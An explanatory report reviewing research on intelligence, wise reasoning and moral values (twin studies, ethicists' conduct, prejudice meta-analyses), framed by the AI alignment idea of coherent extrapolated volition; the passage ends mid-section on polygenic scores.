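# Wisdom, Intelligence and Whether Smarter Minds Hold Better Values

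## Intelligence, wisdom and values: the terms and the question

Psychologists and philosophers both study how intelligence, wisdom and values are related. The central question is whether a person who came to know more and think faster would also come to hold better values, or whether that takes something else, such as wisdom. Some philosophers hold that what is good for people, or right for them to do, depends on what they would want if they were better informed and reasoned more clearly. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want pursued, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if its knowledge and reasoning were improved in similar ways. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

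In this report, values are the things a person cares about and believes to be right. Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century but wisdom only since about 1990, so there is less evidence on wisdom. Most of the evidence on both consists of correlations, which are easy to read too much into.

### General, fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one test of mental ability tend to score well on others, even when the tests are very different. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most people to be quick at matching symbols to numbers and good at finding the rule in a row of abstract shapes. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century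 and found the same pattern in all of them, including some from researchers who had said there was no general ability.

General intelligence, or g, is what different mental tests have in common. When a wide range of people take a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or verbal skill, skills that help on only one test, and error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

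Nobody knows what causes g, which is a statistical regularity. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, worked out how it could arise without any single general ability. Researchers therefore cannot point to one thing in the brain that would have to increase to make someone more intelligent. Deary and colleagues also warn against stretching the concept, because many differences between people, in thinking as well as in character, do not show up in g at all.

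Below g, psychologists distinguish fluid from crystallized intelligence, as Raymond Cattell first did in 1943. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, general information and learned methods. Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others go barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can draw on crystallized intelligence, letting x be the number of one-legged patients and writing x + 2 × ½(100 − x), which equals 100 whatever x is. A child who has never seen an equation might use fluid intelligence to notice that the one-legged patients wear one shoe each and that the others also average one, since half wear two and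 half wear none.

Crystallized and fluid intelligence also change differently with age. Average scores on vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while scores on speed, memory and abstract reasoning fall from young or middle adulthood onward. In Yudkowsky's proposal, "knew more" roughly corresponds to a gain in crystallized intelligence and "thought faster" to a gain in fluid intelligence, but neither phrase refers to judgment about other people.

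### Wise reasoning

Wise reasoning is a way of thinking about conflicts. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) lists its four features: recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge (intellectual humility), recognizing that situations are uncertain and change, taking other people's viewpoints, and looking for a way to reconcile the interests at stake.

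For example, a mother may have given her younger daughter a large sum that the elder daughter now wants repaid to cover the mother's care. If the elder daughter reasons wisely, she will admit that she may not know what the other two agreed at the time, and she will recognize that her sister, who is out of work now, may have a job next year. She will consider the views of her sister, who may have thought the money was a gift, and of her mother, who may mind the quarrel more than the debt. She will also look for an arrangement all three could accept, such as small monthly payments or a smaller inheritance for her sister, though she may still conclude that her sister ought to pay.

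Intelligence would help with parts of this, such as working out what the care will cost. It could also help her build a strong case for the view she started with. Grossmann and Brienza illustrate this with a letter to an advice column from a woman whose husband insists on showing political news clips to their guests. An intelligent but self-focused spouse might list every occasion on which he has done it, and might end up with an angrier husband and a worse marriage. Making such a list is a form of confirmation bias (looking for evidence on one side only). Grossmann and Brienza say that an intelligent person could just as well take the wise route, and claim only that intelligence does not guarantee it.

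They attribute this to the kind of problem. In a well-structured problem, such as choosing the cheaper of two loans, the relevant facts are available and a general rule gives the answer. Family quarrels are ill-structured because people want different things, some of the facts are missing, and it may be unclear what a good outcome would be. Logic and general knowledge still help, but they resolve less of the problem.

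This definition is deliberately narrow. It covers reasoning but leaves out emotion and moral character, which some fuller psychological models of wisdom include. The four features also don't determine what a person cares about. A negotiator could study the other side's viewpoint carefully in order to exploit it, though the search for compromise would then be a pretence. Researchers have to test whether people who reason wisely also treat others better.

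### What a correlation means

Grossmann and Brienza describe wise reasoning as positively but weakly related to scores on standard intelligence tests.

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. To calculate it, researchers convert each person's two scores into distances from the average, counted in standard deviations (a unit of spread equal to 15 points on an IQ scale). They then multiply each person's two distances together and average the products. Someone one standard deviation above average on both measures contributes +1, as does someone one standard deviation below on both, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Someone one standard deviation above on one measure and one below on the other contributes −1. If the positive and negative products cancel, r is 0 and there is no linear relation, so a straight line fitted to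 the data would be flat.

Squaring r gives the share of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that the two measures have in common. For r = .15, that is .0225, or about 2%. A person who scores one standard deviation above average on the first measure should score, on average, only .15 of a standard deviation above average on the second. Using the first measure to predict the second reduces the typical error by only about 1% compared with guessing the average for everyone.

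Percentages of variance mean little to most people. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, recommend turning r into a probability instead, such as the chance that a person in the upper half on one measure is also in the upper half on the other.

If the measures are unrelated, half of all people are above the first median (the score that splits a group in two), and half of those are above the second, so a quarter are above both. A positive correlation pushes that quarter up. For scores that follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, derives the exact amount by adding up the gain as the correlation rises from zero to r:

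P(above both medians) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π

Here arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, with angles in radians. Half of all people are above the first median, so dividing by one half gives the chance for a person already known to be among them:

P(above the second median, given above the first) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .15, arcsin(r) is about .151. Dividing by π gives .048, and adding .5 gives a chance of about 55%. For r = .20, the chance is about 56%.

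| Correlation (r) | Variance in common | Chance of being in the upper half on one measure, given the upper half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .15 | 2% | 55% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% |
| .40 | 16% | 63% |
| .80 | 64% | 80% |

The row for .40 matches a well-known example that Liu and colleagues use, the heights of fathers and sons in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896. At that correlation, a son has a 63% chance of being taller than average if his father is. The correlation in the .80 row is about as strong as such links get in intelligence research. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to .8 between test scores at age 11 and national examination results at 16.

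A correlation of .15 is almost useless for predicting how any one person will turn out, but it can matter across a population. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood intelligence and later mortality at about .15 to .20. In that research, an extra 15 IQ points in youth typically goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. Likewise, a small correlation between intelligence and some moral attitude could be real even if it were a poor guide to an individual's views.

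### From correlation to cause

A correlation compares different people, but the question here is whether one person's values would change if that person knew more and thought faster. Answering it requires knowing what causes what. The same correlation between schooling and tolerance could arise in at least three ways. Schooling may make people more tolerant, or a tolerant, curious temperament may keep them in school. Or neither may affect the other, and certain parents, through their genes or the homes they provide, may tend to raise children who both study longer and are more tolerant.

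Experiments could settle it, but no one can assign children at random to leave school at 15 or to have a higher IQ. Researchers usually use statistical adjustment instead, comparing people whose parents had similar incomes, for example, or who live in the same town. This accounts only for influences they have measured.

The discordant-twin design controls for genes and shared upbringing at once. Identical twins share their genes and, if they grew up together, their home. Researchers find pairs who differ in, say, education (one twin went to university, the other did not) and compare the twins within each pair. If the better-educated twins are on average more tolerant, genes and shared upbringing can't explain the difference. If the twins are equally tolerant on average, the original correlation between education and tolerance probably came from shared genes or upbringing. Fraternal twins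 and ordinary siblings make a weaker comparison because they share only about half of the genetic variation.

Ahlskog and Oskarsson (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders Across Three Domains*, used the design to measure how far ordinary adjustment falls short. They studied identical twins born between 1943 and 1958 who had said in a Swedish survey how far they agreed with 34 policy proposals, such as cutting taxes or banning private cars from inner cities. They estimated the effect of each possible influence on these opinions in three ways. The first adjusted only for age and sex. The second added the usual controls, including home municipality, occupation, income and the parents' education. The third compared the twins in each pair with each other.

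The usual controls reduced the estimated association between years of education and political preferences to about 67% of its original size. Comparing twins reduced it further, to 33% of the controlled estimate. For IQ, 84% of the controlled estimate remained after the twin comparison, but this fell to 52% when Ahlskog and Oskarsson considered only the proposals where IQ had initially seemed to matter. As a rule of thumb, they attribute about half of a carefully adjusted association to family background. The proposals measure political preference, and one answer need not show better values than another, but the same caution applies to any study that compares more and less educated people without accounting for family background.

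Twin comparisons cannot remove influences that differ between the twins. If one twin fell seriously ill at 16, the illness might have both cut short that twin's schooling and changed his or her outlook, and the comparison would make the change in outlook look like an effect of schooling. Twin comparisons can also leave the direction of cause unclear. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives an example from medicine. If one twin loses weight because of a disease that is still developing, a comparison of the twins will make low weight look deadlier than it is.

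Measurement error is a subtler problem, because it can make a real effect disappear. The true difference between identical twins is often small, so random error makes up much of the difference that a test measures. In Ahlskog and Oskarsson's formula for the simplest case, with a single influence under study, the twin comparison recovers a fraction 1 − e/(1 − ρ) of the true effect, where e is the share of error in the measure and ρ is the correlation between the twins' scores. If a test has 10% error and twins' scores on it correlate at .7, an ordinary comparison of unrelated people would understate the effect by a tenth, while the twin comparison would understate it by a third.

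Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error*, simulated sibling pairs in whom one trait truly affected another and family background played no part. With 40% error in the measure and a correlation of .6 between siblings, the estimated effect within families dropped to zero. A researcher who saw only that result would have wrongly concluded that family background explained the link between the traits. This problem is fairly small for schooling, which official registers record accurately. It is much greater for traits measured with a short questionnaire, so a twin study that finds no effect of such a trait may only reflect a poor questionnaire.

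## What would count as having better values

A twin study can show that schooling changes people's opinions, but not that the new opinions are better. That judgment requires a standard, and researchers can easily choose one that matches their own politics. If a survey found that more intelligent people are more likely to support legalizing cannabis, a researcher who favors legalization could report that intelligence improves values, while one who opposes it could report that intelligence makes them worse.

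Psychologists have mostly relied on four standards that seem less partisan: whether people reason from moral principles, which moral concerns they endorse, how prejudiced and authoritarian they are, and how they behave.

### Reasoning from principles

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued from the late 1950s that moral judgment develops in stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons rather than in what they thought Heinz should do. Someone at an early stage might say that Heinz could go to prison, and someone at a later stage that stealing is against the law. At the highest stages, which Kohlberg called postconventional, people judge the laws themselves by principles, such as that a life matters more than property. In theory people can defend either decision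 at any stage, so the standard does not seem to favor particular opinions.

The psychologist James Rest turned this theory into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, in the 1970s. In the second version, which *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* describes, people read five dilemmas and rank 12 issues for each by importance. Some of the issues concern personal interests, some concern social rules, and some concern moral ideals. Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, used a shorter version with three dilemmas and eight questions on each. For every question, people choose the most important of three reasons, only one of which is postconventional. Their score is

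P = (postconventional reasons chosen ÷ 24) × 100

so someone who picks the postconventional reason 12 times scores 50.

People taking the Defining Issues Test choose among reasons that someone else has written, which may reward good readers. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, gave it to adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. In two studies, these adolescents scored higher than average children their age and higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Their verbal ability appeared to account for the lead, and Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the test measures anything distinct from it. If they are right, scores on this test correlate with intelligence partly because the test measures verbal ability, which is part of intelligence.

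Defenders of the test draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of measures of moral decision-making, counts the test's links with cognitive ability and education as evidence that it works, and calls it a candidate for a gold standard. Kohlberg's theory predicts such links because it treats moral judgment as partly an intellectual achievement. The links may be a good reason to use the test in other research, but they are a poor reason to use it here, where the question is whether intelligence brings better values. A fairer trial would compare people of equal verbal ability to see whether those who score higher on the test also judge or behave differently.

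Critics also say that the test rewards liberal politics. Rest and colleagues list this among the main objections to Kohlberg in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, along with sexism and cultural bias. Han checked for political, religious and gender bias in the answers of more than 1,400 students at a public university in the southern United States. Among students with the same underlying level of postconventional reasoning, no question noticeably favored Democrats over Republicans, or one religious group over another. This is good evidence that the wording is fair. But a thoughtful conservative might still dispute that reasoning from abstract principles is morally better than respect for law and custom, and Han's results don't settle that question.

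### Moral foundations, prejudice and authoritarianism

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory to describe a wider range of moral concerns than Kohlberg had. The theory covers loyalty, authority and purity as well as care and fairness, and their questionnaires measure how much weight a person gives to each. Liberals tend to stress care and fairness, which protect individuals, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups together.

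The questionnaires have no right answers, so they can measure a change in someone's values but not whether it is an improvement. A researcher who counts only care and fairness as moral will find that liberals have better values, while one who adds up all five concerns may find that conservatives do.

Low prejudice has broader support as a standard, since people of most political views at least say that prejudice is wrong. Researchers often measure it alongside right-wing authoritarianism (deference to established authorities and hostility toward people who defy convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). But these two scales may measure politics. Heaven, Ciarrochi and Leeson defend their use of both scales in *Revisiting the link between low verbal intelligence and ideology* by saying that they treat them as measures of ideology. In that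 case, a low score shows that someone rejects certain right-wing ideas, which is different from being fair to everyone.

Measured prejudice also depends on which groups researchers ask about. *Cognitive Style and Political Animosity* (2024) starts from the observation that American liberals and conservatives both express hostility toward their opponents. Someone who is warm toward immigrants and despises evangelical Christians will seem unprejudiced in a survey about immigrants alone.

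### Conduct

People with different politics agree most about basic conduct, such as being honest or giving to others at some cost to themselves. For example, in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked 573 professors to rate how good or bad it would be to steal $1,000 from a house where they were guests. All but one rated it as bad.

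But behavior is hard to observe, and people describe their own too favorably. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors e-mails that seemed to come from students. Professors who had claimed to answer at least 98% of such messages answered 64.3% of them, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Behavior can also mislead us about motives. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may be honest or may just want customers to come back, and we could tell which only if the shopkeeper had a chance to cheat unnoticed.

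A very able lawyer might score near the bottom on every measure of prejudice and defend her opinions with principles of equal rights, but pad her expenses whenever nobody will check. A clerk in the next office might distrust immigrants and think people should obey rules because they are the rules, but hand in a wallet full of cash that he finds in an empty corridor. The lawyer has better values according to the Defining Issues Test and the prejudice scales, but the clerk has better values if they are judged by conduct. A moral foundations questionnaire would describe their values without ranking them. Averaging the scores would not help, because someone would have to decide how much a padded expense claim counts against a prejudice, which is a moral judgment.

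### Values, judgment and conduct

The standards disagree partly because they measure different things: holding good values, judging well what those values require in a particular case, and acting on that judgment.

The lawyer could be failing at any of these. She may not care about honesty, despite her talk of principle. She may care, but have persuaded herself that the firm owes her the money. Or she may know that she is stealing and do it anyway. The expense claim looks the same in each case. Rest divided morality in a similar way, into sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and character, as Fasko and Fair (2025) recount in *Intelligence and Moral Development*. His test covers only reasoning.

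More knowledge and faster thinking would most obviously help with judgment. They could help someone who wants to relieve poverty work out which charity does the most good, but it is less clear why they would make someone indifferent to poverty start to care. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what people would want, so weakness of will in their conduct is less of a problem for it. When the lawyer keeps giving in to temptation, an AI acting on her wishes could ignore the lapses if she sincerely wants to be honest, but not if they reveal what she really wants.

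### How ethics professors behave

Professional ethicists spend their careers reasoning about right and wrong, so if skill at moral reasoning improves conduct, it ought to show in theirs. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared them with philosophers in other specialties and, where they could, with professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 measures, including these:

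| Behavior | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library books missing or over a year overdue | 8.5% | 5.7% | – |
| Votes cast per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Student e-mails answered | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Conference fee paid | 74% | 76% | – |
| Cup left behind at a conference session | 17% | 18% | – |
| Ate meat from a mammal at last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
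| Gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The last two rows come from a survey of professors, which 58% of the 980 approached returned. The other rows come from records or direct observation. The library figures compare ethics books with other philosophy books in the catalogs of 32 academic libraries, using fairly obscure books that mostly specialists would borrow. The conference rows compare people at ethics sessions with people at other sessions. Participants owed the conference fee, but nobody enforced it.

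Ethicists did clearly better than other philosophers only in how much they said they gave to charity, and a direct test did not confirm the difference. Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they replied. The offer raised the other philosophers' response rate from 59% to 67%, but the ethicists' rate stayed at 59%.

Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 of the measures and counted how often people fell short of the relevant norm. Ethicists fell short in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favor to 0.8 points against them. A large difference on these measures is therefore unlikely. The choice of measures is disputable, and Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that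 they picked what was easy to count and did not look at, for example, how gently ethicists speak to their children. But they found that most ethicists accept many of the norms, so they were mostly judging ethicists by standards the ethicists shared.

The ethicists' opinions did differ from those of other professors. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet more than a third of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. Across all the issues, opinion and conduct were only weakly correlated, at .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for professors outside philosophy.

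### Is moral reasoning powerless?

Haidt cites these studies to support his view that people mostly act on intuition and find their reasons afterward. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, agree that the results fit this view. But it does not easily explain why some ethicists condemn eating meat and still eat it. If they chose their principles to excuse their habits, they probably would not condemn it.

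Concluding from ethicists' conduct that reasoning has little effect on behavior also assumes that ethicists started out no worse than their colleagues. Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that people with weak moral feelings may be drawn to ethics because they are puzzled by what everyone else finds obvious, and may then reason their way up to average. Alternatively, reflection may improve conduct only on the topics an ethicist studies. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less trash than others (3% against 12%), but the 3% was only two people out of 67, and tidy people may choose environmental ethics.

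Reflection may also improve behavior in some cases and worsen it in others. Someone on the couch while a spouse washes the dishes may think it over and get up, or may conclude that after such a long day it is fine to stay put. If the two happen about equally often, people who reflect a lot will behave no better on average, even though reasoning often changes what they do. Rust and Schwitzgebel do not choose among these explanations, and their data cannot separate them.

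In *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical?* (Blog of the APA, 2019), the philosopher Michael Sigrist accepts the finding and attributes it to the subject matter of academic ethics. He writes that academic ethicists ask impersonal questions, such as whether it is permissible to have children, while being good is mainly a matter of forgiving people, controlling one's anger and being kind to a difficult colleague. He calls this personal wisdom. The distinction could explain why ethicists are no more courteous than other people. It explains their meat-eating less well, because they had reached a definite conclusion about something they do every week.

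Some ethicists may deliberately keep their work separate from their lives. In a blog post that Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* discusses, Schwitzgebel considers the argument that ethicists are meant to be "scholars, not saints". A philosopher who would have to give up his children's college fund if an argument succeeded has a strong motive to find fault with it. If he weren't expected to live by his conclusions, he might judge the argument better while behaving just as before. But he would also lose one way of finding out what is wrong with a demanding principle, which is to try living by it (Daily Nous 2017).

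Comparing professions cannot settle how much effect reasoning has, because people choose their professions. In a controlled study, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in groups for 50 minutes. Afterward, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group, according to UC Riverside (2020). Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that meat also fell from 52% to 45% of the meat group's spending on the campus meal plan, with no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. The three researchers later extended the work to 730 more students in *Students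 Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*.

The researchers assigned the topics, so students who already cared about animals could not choose the meat group. The video and the classmates may have helped persuade students, so we cannot attribute the whole effect to the article's argument.

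## Whether more intelligent people hold better values

On average, people who score higher on intelligence tests are slightly less prejudiced and clearly less authoritarian, and they cooperate more in some laboratory games. But in two British studies they gave less weight to every kind of moral concern, including care for others, and American data suggest that they have prejudices of their own. The link between intelligence and tolerance also weakens when researchers compare twins with each other.

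### Prejudice and authoritarianism

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of decades of research, meaning that it averages the results of many studies and gives larger ones more weight. Cognitive ability correlated at −.20 with right-wing attitudes (67 samples, 84,017 people) and at −.19 with prejudice (23 samples, 27,011 people), so people with higher cognitive ability tended to show less of both. With a correlation of this size, someone in the top half of the population for cognitive ability has about a 56% chance of being in the less prejudiced half.

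The averages hide large differences between attitudes:

| Attitude | Samples | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 27 | −.30 |
| Dogmatism | 13 | −.17 |
| Conservatism | 27 | −.13 |
| Ethnocentrism (hostility to other ethnic groups in general) | 9 | −.28 |
| Prejudice toward specific groups | 14 | −.16 |

The weakest of these correlations is with conservatism, which is also the attitude that has least to do with better or worse values.

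A meta-analysis can exaggerate a link if small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Onraet and colleagues found little sign of this. Their preferred correction weakened the correlation for right-wing attitudes to −.15 and for authoritarianism to −.23, and barely changed the correlations for prejudice.

The usual explanation is that a changing, complicated society is tiring to make sense of, so people who find this harder prefer clear rules and firm lines between groups. Onraet and colleagues point to experiments in which alcohol, distraction or time pressure made people lean more conservative. The experiments show that these conditions caused the shift, but alcohol affects more than reasoning ability, so weaker reasoning may not be what caused it.

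Right-wing attitudes had a stronger negative correlation with scores on tests of acquired knowledge (−.23) than with scores on tests of fluid intelligence (−.13). This suggests that knowing more may matter more than thinking faster. Schooling supplies much of that knowledge, so it may account for part of the link.

Differences in intelligence seem to come before differences in racial attitudes. Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, used two national British data sets covering 15,874 people and found that lower general intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely through conservative ideology. Adult racism cannot have lowered childhood test scores, but the child's family could have influenced both the scores and the later racism.

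### Cooperation in repeated games

Games played for money record what people do, rather than what they say in attitude surveys. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave University of Warwick students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play in groups of similar ability. The students did not know how the researchers had sorted them.

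The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points. If both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If one player defected in the first round and both defected from then on, the first defector could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. That player would gain two points in the first round but finish the match with 67 fewer on average.

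Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. As they played more matches, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the more able group but stayed at about 40% in the other. Much of the gap arose because less able players more often defected just after both sides had cooperated, which gained them the two points but ended cooperation that benefited both players.

Kindness does not seem to explain the difference. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterward whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, which made cooperation less rewarding, both groups mostly defected, except in one session. In games without a tempting short-term gain, the two groups did about equally well once they had settled on a pattern of play.

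More intelligent players can also use their ability less generously. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation suffered because more intelligent players were less willing to trust partners of lower intelligence. In a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each better for one of them, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

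According to the University of Bath, people with higher cognitive ability tend to trust others more in high-income countries, but this link is much weaker in poorer ones. The university suggests that people in unstable places have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. Intelligence may help people learn what works where they live, which is not the same as caring about others.

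### Rising test scores and moral progress

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that improvements in reasoning helped to drive the twentieth century's moral progress, including the spread of civil rights and the decline of violence. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the century, a trend named the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning. Pinker thought that people who are used to reasoning about hypothetical cases can more easily step outside their own position and see that a rule they would hate to live under is unfair to others.

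Flynn gave an example from his own family in a 2013 talk. He and his brother had asked their father, who was born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up Black. Their father called it the dumbest thing they had ever said and asked who had ever woken up Black. He would not consider the hypothetical, so he never engaged with their argument.

Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. The philosopher John Gray objected in a 2011 review that some heirs of the Enlightenment, such as the Jacobins of the French Revolution, defended mass violence with reasoned arguments. Psychologists have pointed out that test scores rose much less on vocabulary and arithmetic than on abstract puzzles, which is not the pattern expected from a rise in general intelligence. The timing also fits only loosely, since scores were already rising during the decades of the two world wars.

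The small size of the correlation is another difficulty for the view that rising intelligence reduced prejudice. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. Over those 63 years, the Flynn effect would have added about 19 IQ points, or 1.26 standard deviations. The correlation between fluid intelligence and prejudice in Onraet and colleagues' data is −.15. If that correlation were entirely causal, the IQ gain would have reduced prejudice by 1.26 × .15, or about .19 of a standard deviation. If prejudice is normally distributed, that would have raised approval from 4% to about 6%.

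Pinker's defenders could answer that a few people who reason well may persuade legislators and judges, and that everyone else may then grow up with the new law and take it for granted. A correlation between individuals would not show this effect. But on this account, most people's values improved much more because of what others told them and what their society came to expect than because of their own reasoning ability.

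### Evidence against a general link

In *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) report two studies of 1,320 people in total. They used a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which covers care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. People with higher general intelligence tended to endorse all six less strongly. The coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, were −.24 for the group-binding concerns and −.19 for care and equality in the first study, and −.25 and −.18 in the second. If intelligence improved values in general, we would expect more intelligent people to care more about harm and fairness at least, but these studies found the opposite.

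Dolan (2025) describes two studies in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. In the first, 463 people took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests about two weeks after completing a moral questionnaire. In the second, 857 people did both in one sitting, and the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. They compared four predictions, including the popular one that intelligence strengthens care and equality while weakening loyalty, authority and purity. The prediction that intelligence weakens all the moral foundations fitted the data best in both studies.

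Questionnaires like this one measure how strongly people agree with general moral statements, so someone who quickly thinks of exceptions may score lower while caring just as much. The finding also conflicts with a much larger survey of more than 15,000 Australian adults, in which more intelligent people put more weight on benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less on security, tradition and conformity (Hedrih, 2024, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*). Scoring might explain part of the conflict. Researchers often score such surveys by comparing each answer with the same person's other answers, so more intelligent people could rate every value lower than other people do and still place benevolence higher among their own values.

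More intelligent people do not seem to favor a particular moral theory either. In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) asked 675 people in three studies about dilemmas in which killing or harming one person would save several others. Approving of the sacrifice is the consequentialist answer, because consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. Cognitive ability was almost unrelated to giving this answer (a correlation of −.02), although psychologists have often linked the answer to deliberate reasoning and its rejection to emotion. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that the data favored no relation over a positive one by about seven to one. They suggest that a willingness to stop and think may matter even though ability does not. However, the three results varied considerably, and two of the samples consisted of Belgian undergraduates, who probably differ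 less in ability than the general population.

Very able people also seem to hold ordinary political views. In a German project that began in 1987, researchers tested more than 7,000 third-graders, then followed a gifted group with IQs of at least 130 and a matched group with IQs near 100. Maximilian Krolo and his colleagues analysed a survey that 87 of the gifted group and 71 of the comparison group answered at about age 43. *High IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the groups did not differ reliably on a left–right scale or in their support for free markets, socialism or personal liberty. Gifted men were less conservative than the other men, but the women showed no such difference.

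These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. If the correlation of −.13 between ability and conservatism holds, a gap of 30 IQ points should produce a difference in conservatism of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A study with groups this small would detect that difference only about 37% of the time. The German data do count against the idea that gifted people have radically different politics.

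### Whom abler people dislike

Most research on prejudice has asked about ethnic minorities, gay people and other groups that conservatives tend to view less warmly. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, used a wider range of groups and a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability expressed more prejudice toward groups that seem liberal or unconventional, or that people do not choose to belong to, while those with higher ability expressed more toward groups that seem conservative or conventional, or that people choose to join. PsyPost gives Christians, the military and big business as examples of groups that drew more prejudice from people with higher ability. Overall, people with higher and lower ability were about equally prejudiced.

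The ability test was essentially a vocabulary test, as Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016), so the result may partly reflect education. Still, the result suggests that people with higher ability are less tolerant in general than the correlation of −.19 implies.

Whether the two kinds of prejudice are equally bad is a moral question. Someone could argue that it is worse to dislike people for their ethnicity, which they cannot change, than for joining an army or running a corporation, which they chose to do. If so, more intelligent people's prejudices are less serious. But many people never really choose their religion, and an employer who rejects applicants for being evangelical Christians treats them unfairly whether or not they could have believed something else.

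### What remains after comparing relatives

Family background could produce these links without intelligence having any effect on values. In *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2026), Ruks, Kandler and colleagues tested this with 6,144 German twins. They measured the twins' intelligence and, four years later, their authoritarianism and social dominance orientation (support for group hierarchy). Their statistical model allowed for measurement error.

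Across the whole sample, more intelligent people scored lower on authoritarianism and social dominance, as in earlier research. When Ruks and colleagues compared identical twins with each other, they found that family background had substantially inflated both links. Shared genes explained part of the link with authoritarianism. For social dominance, the main cause was the twins' shared environment. Ruks and colleagues conclude that researchers often overstate how far cognitive ability makes people more liberal, so a smaller effect is still possible.

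Another approach uses DNA directly. People's DNA differs at millions of points, and geneticists have identified many where one version is slightly more common among people who do well on cognitive tests. Each makes a tiny difference, so researchers add them up in a polygenic score:

score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + …

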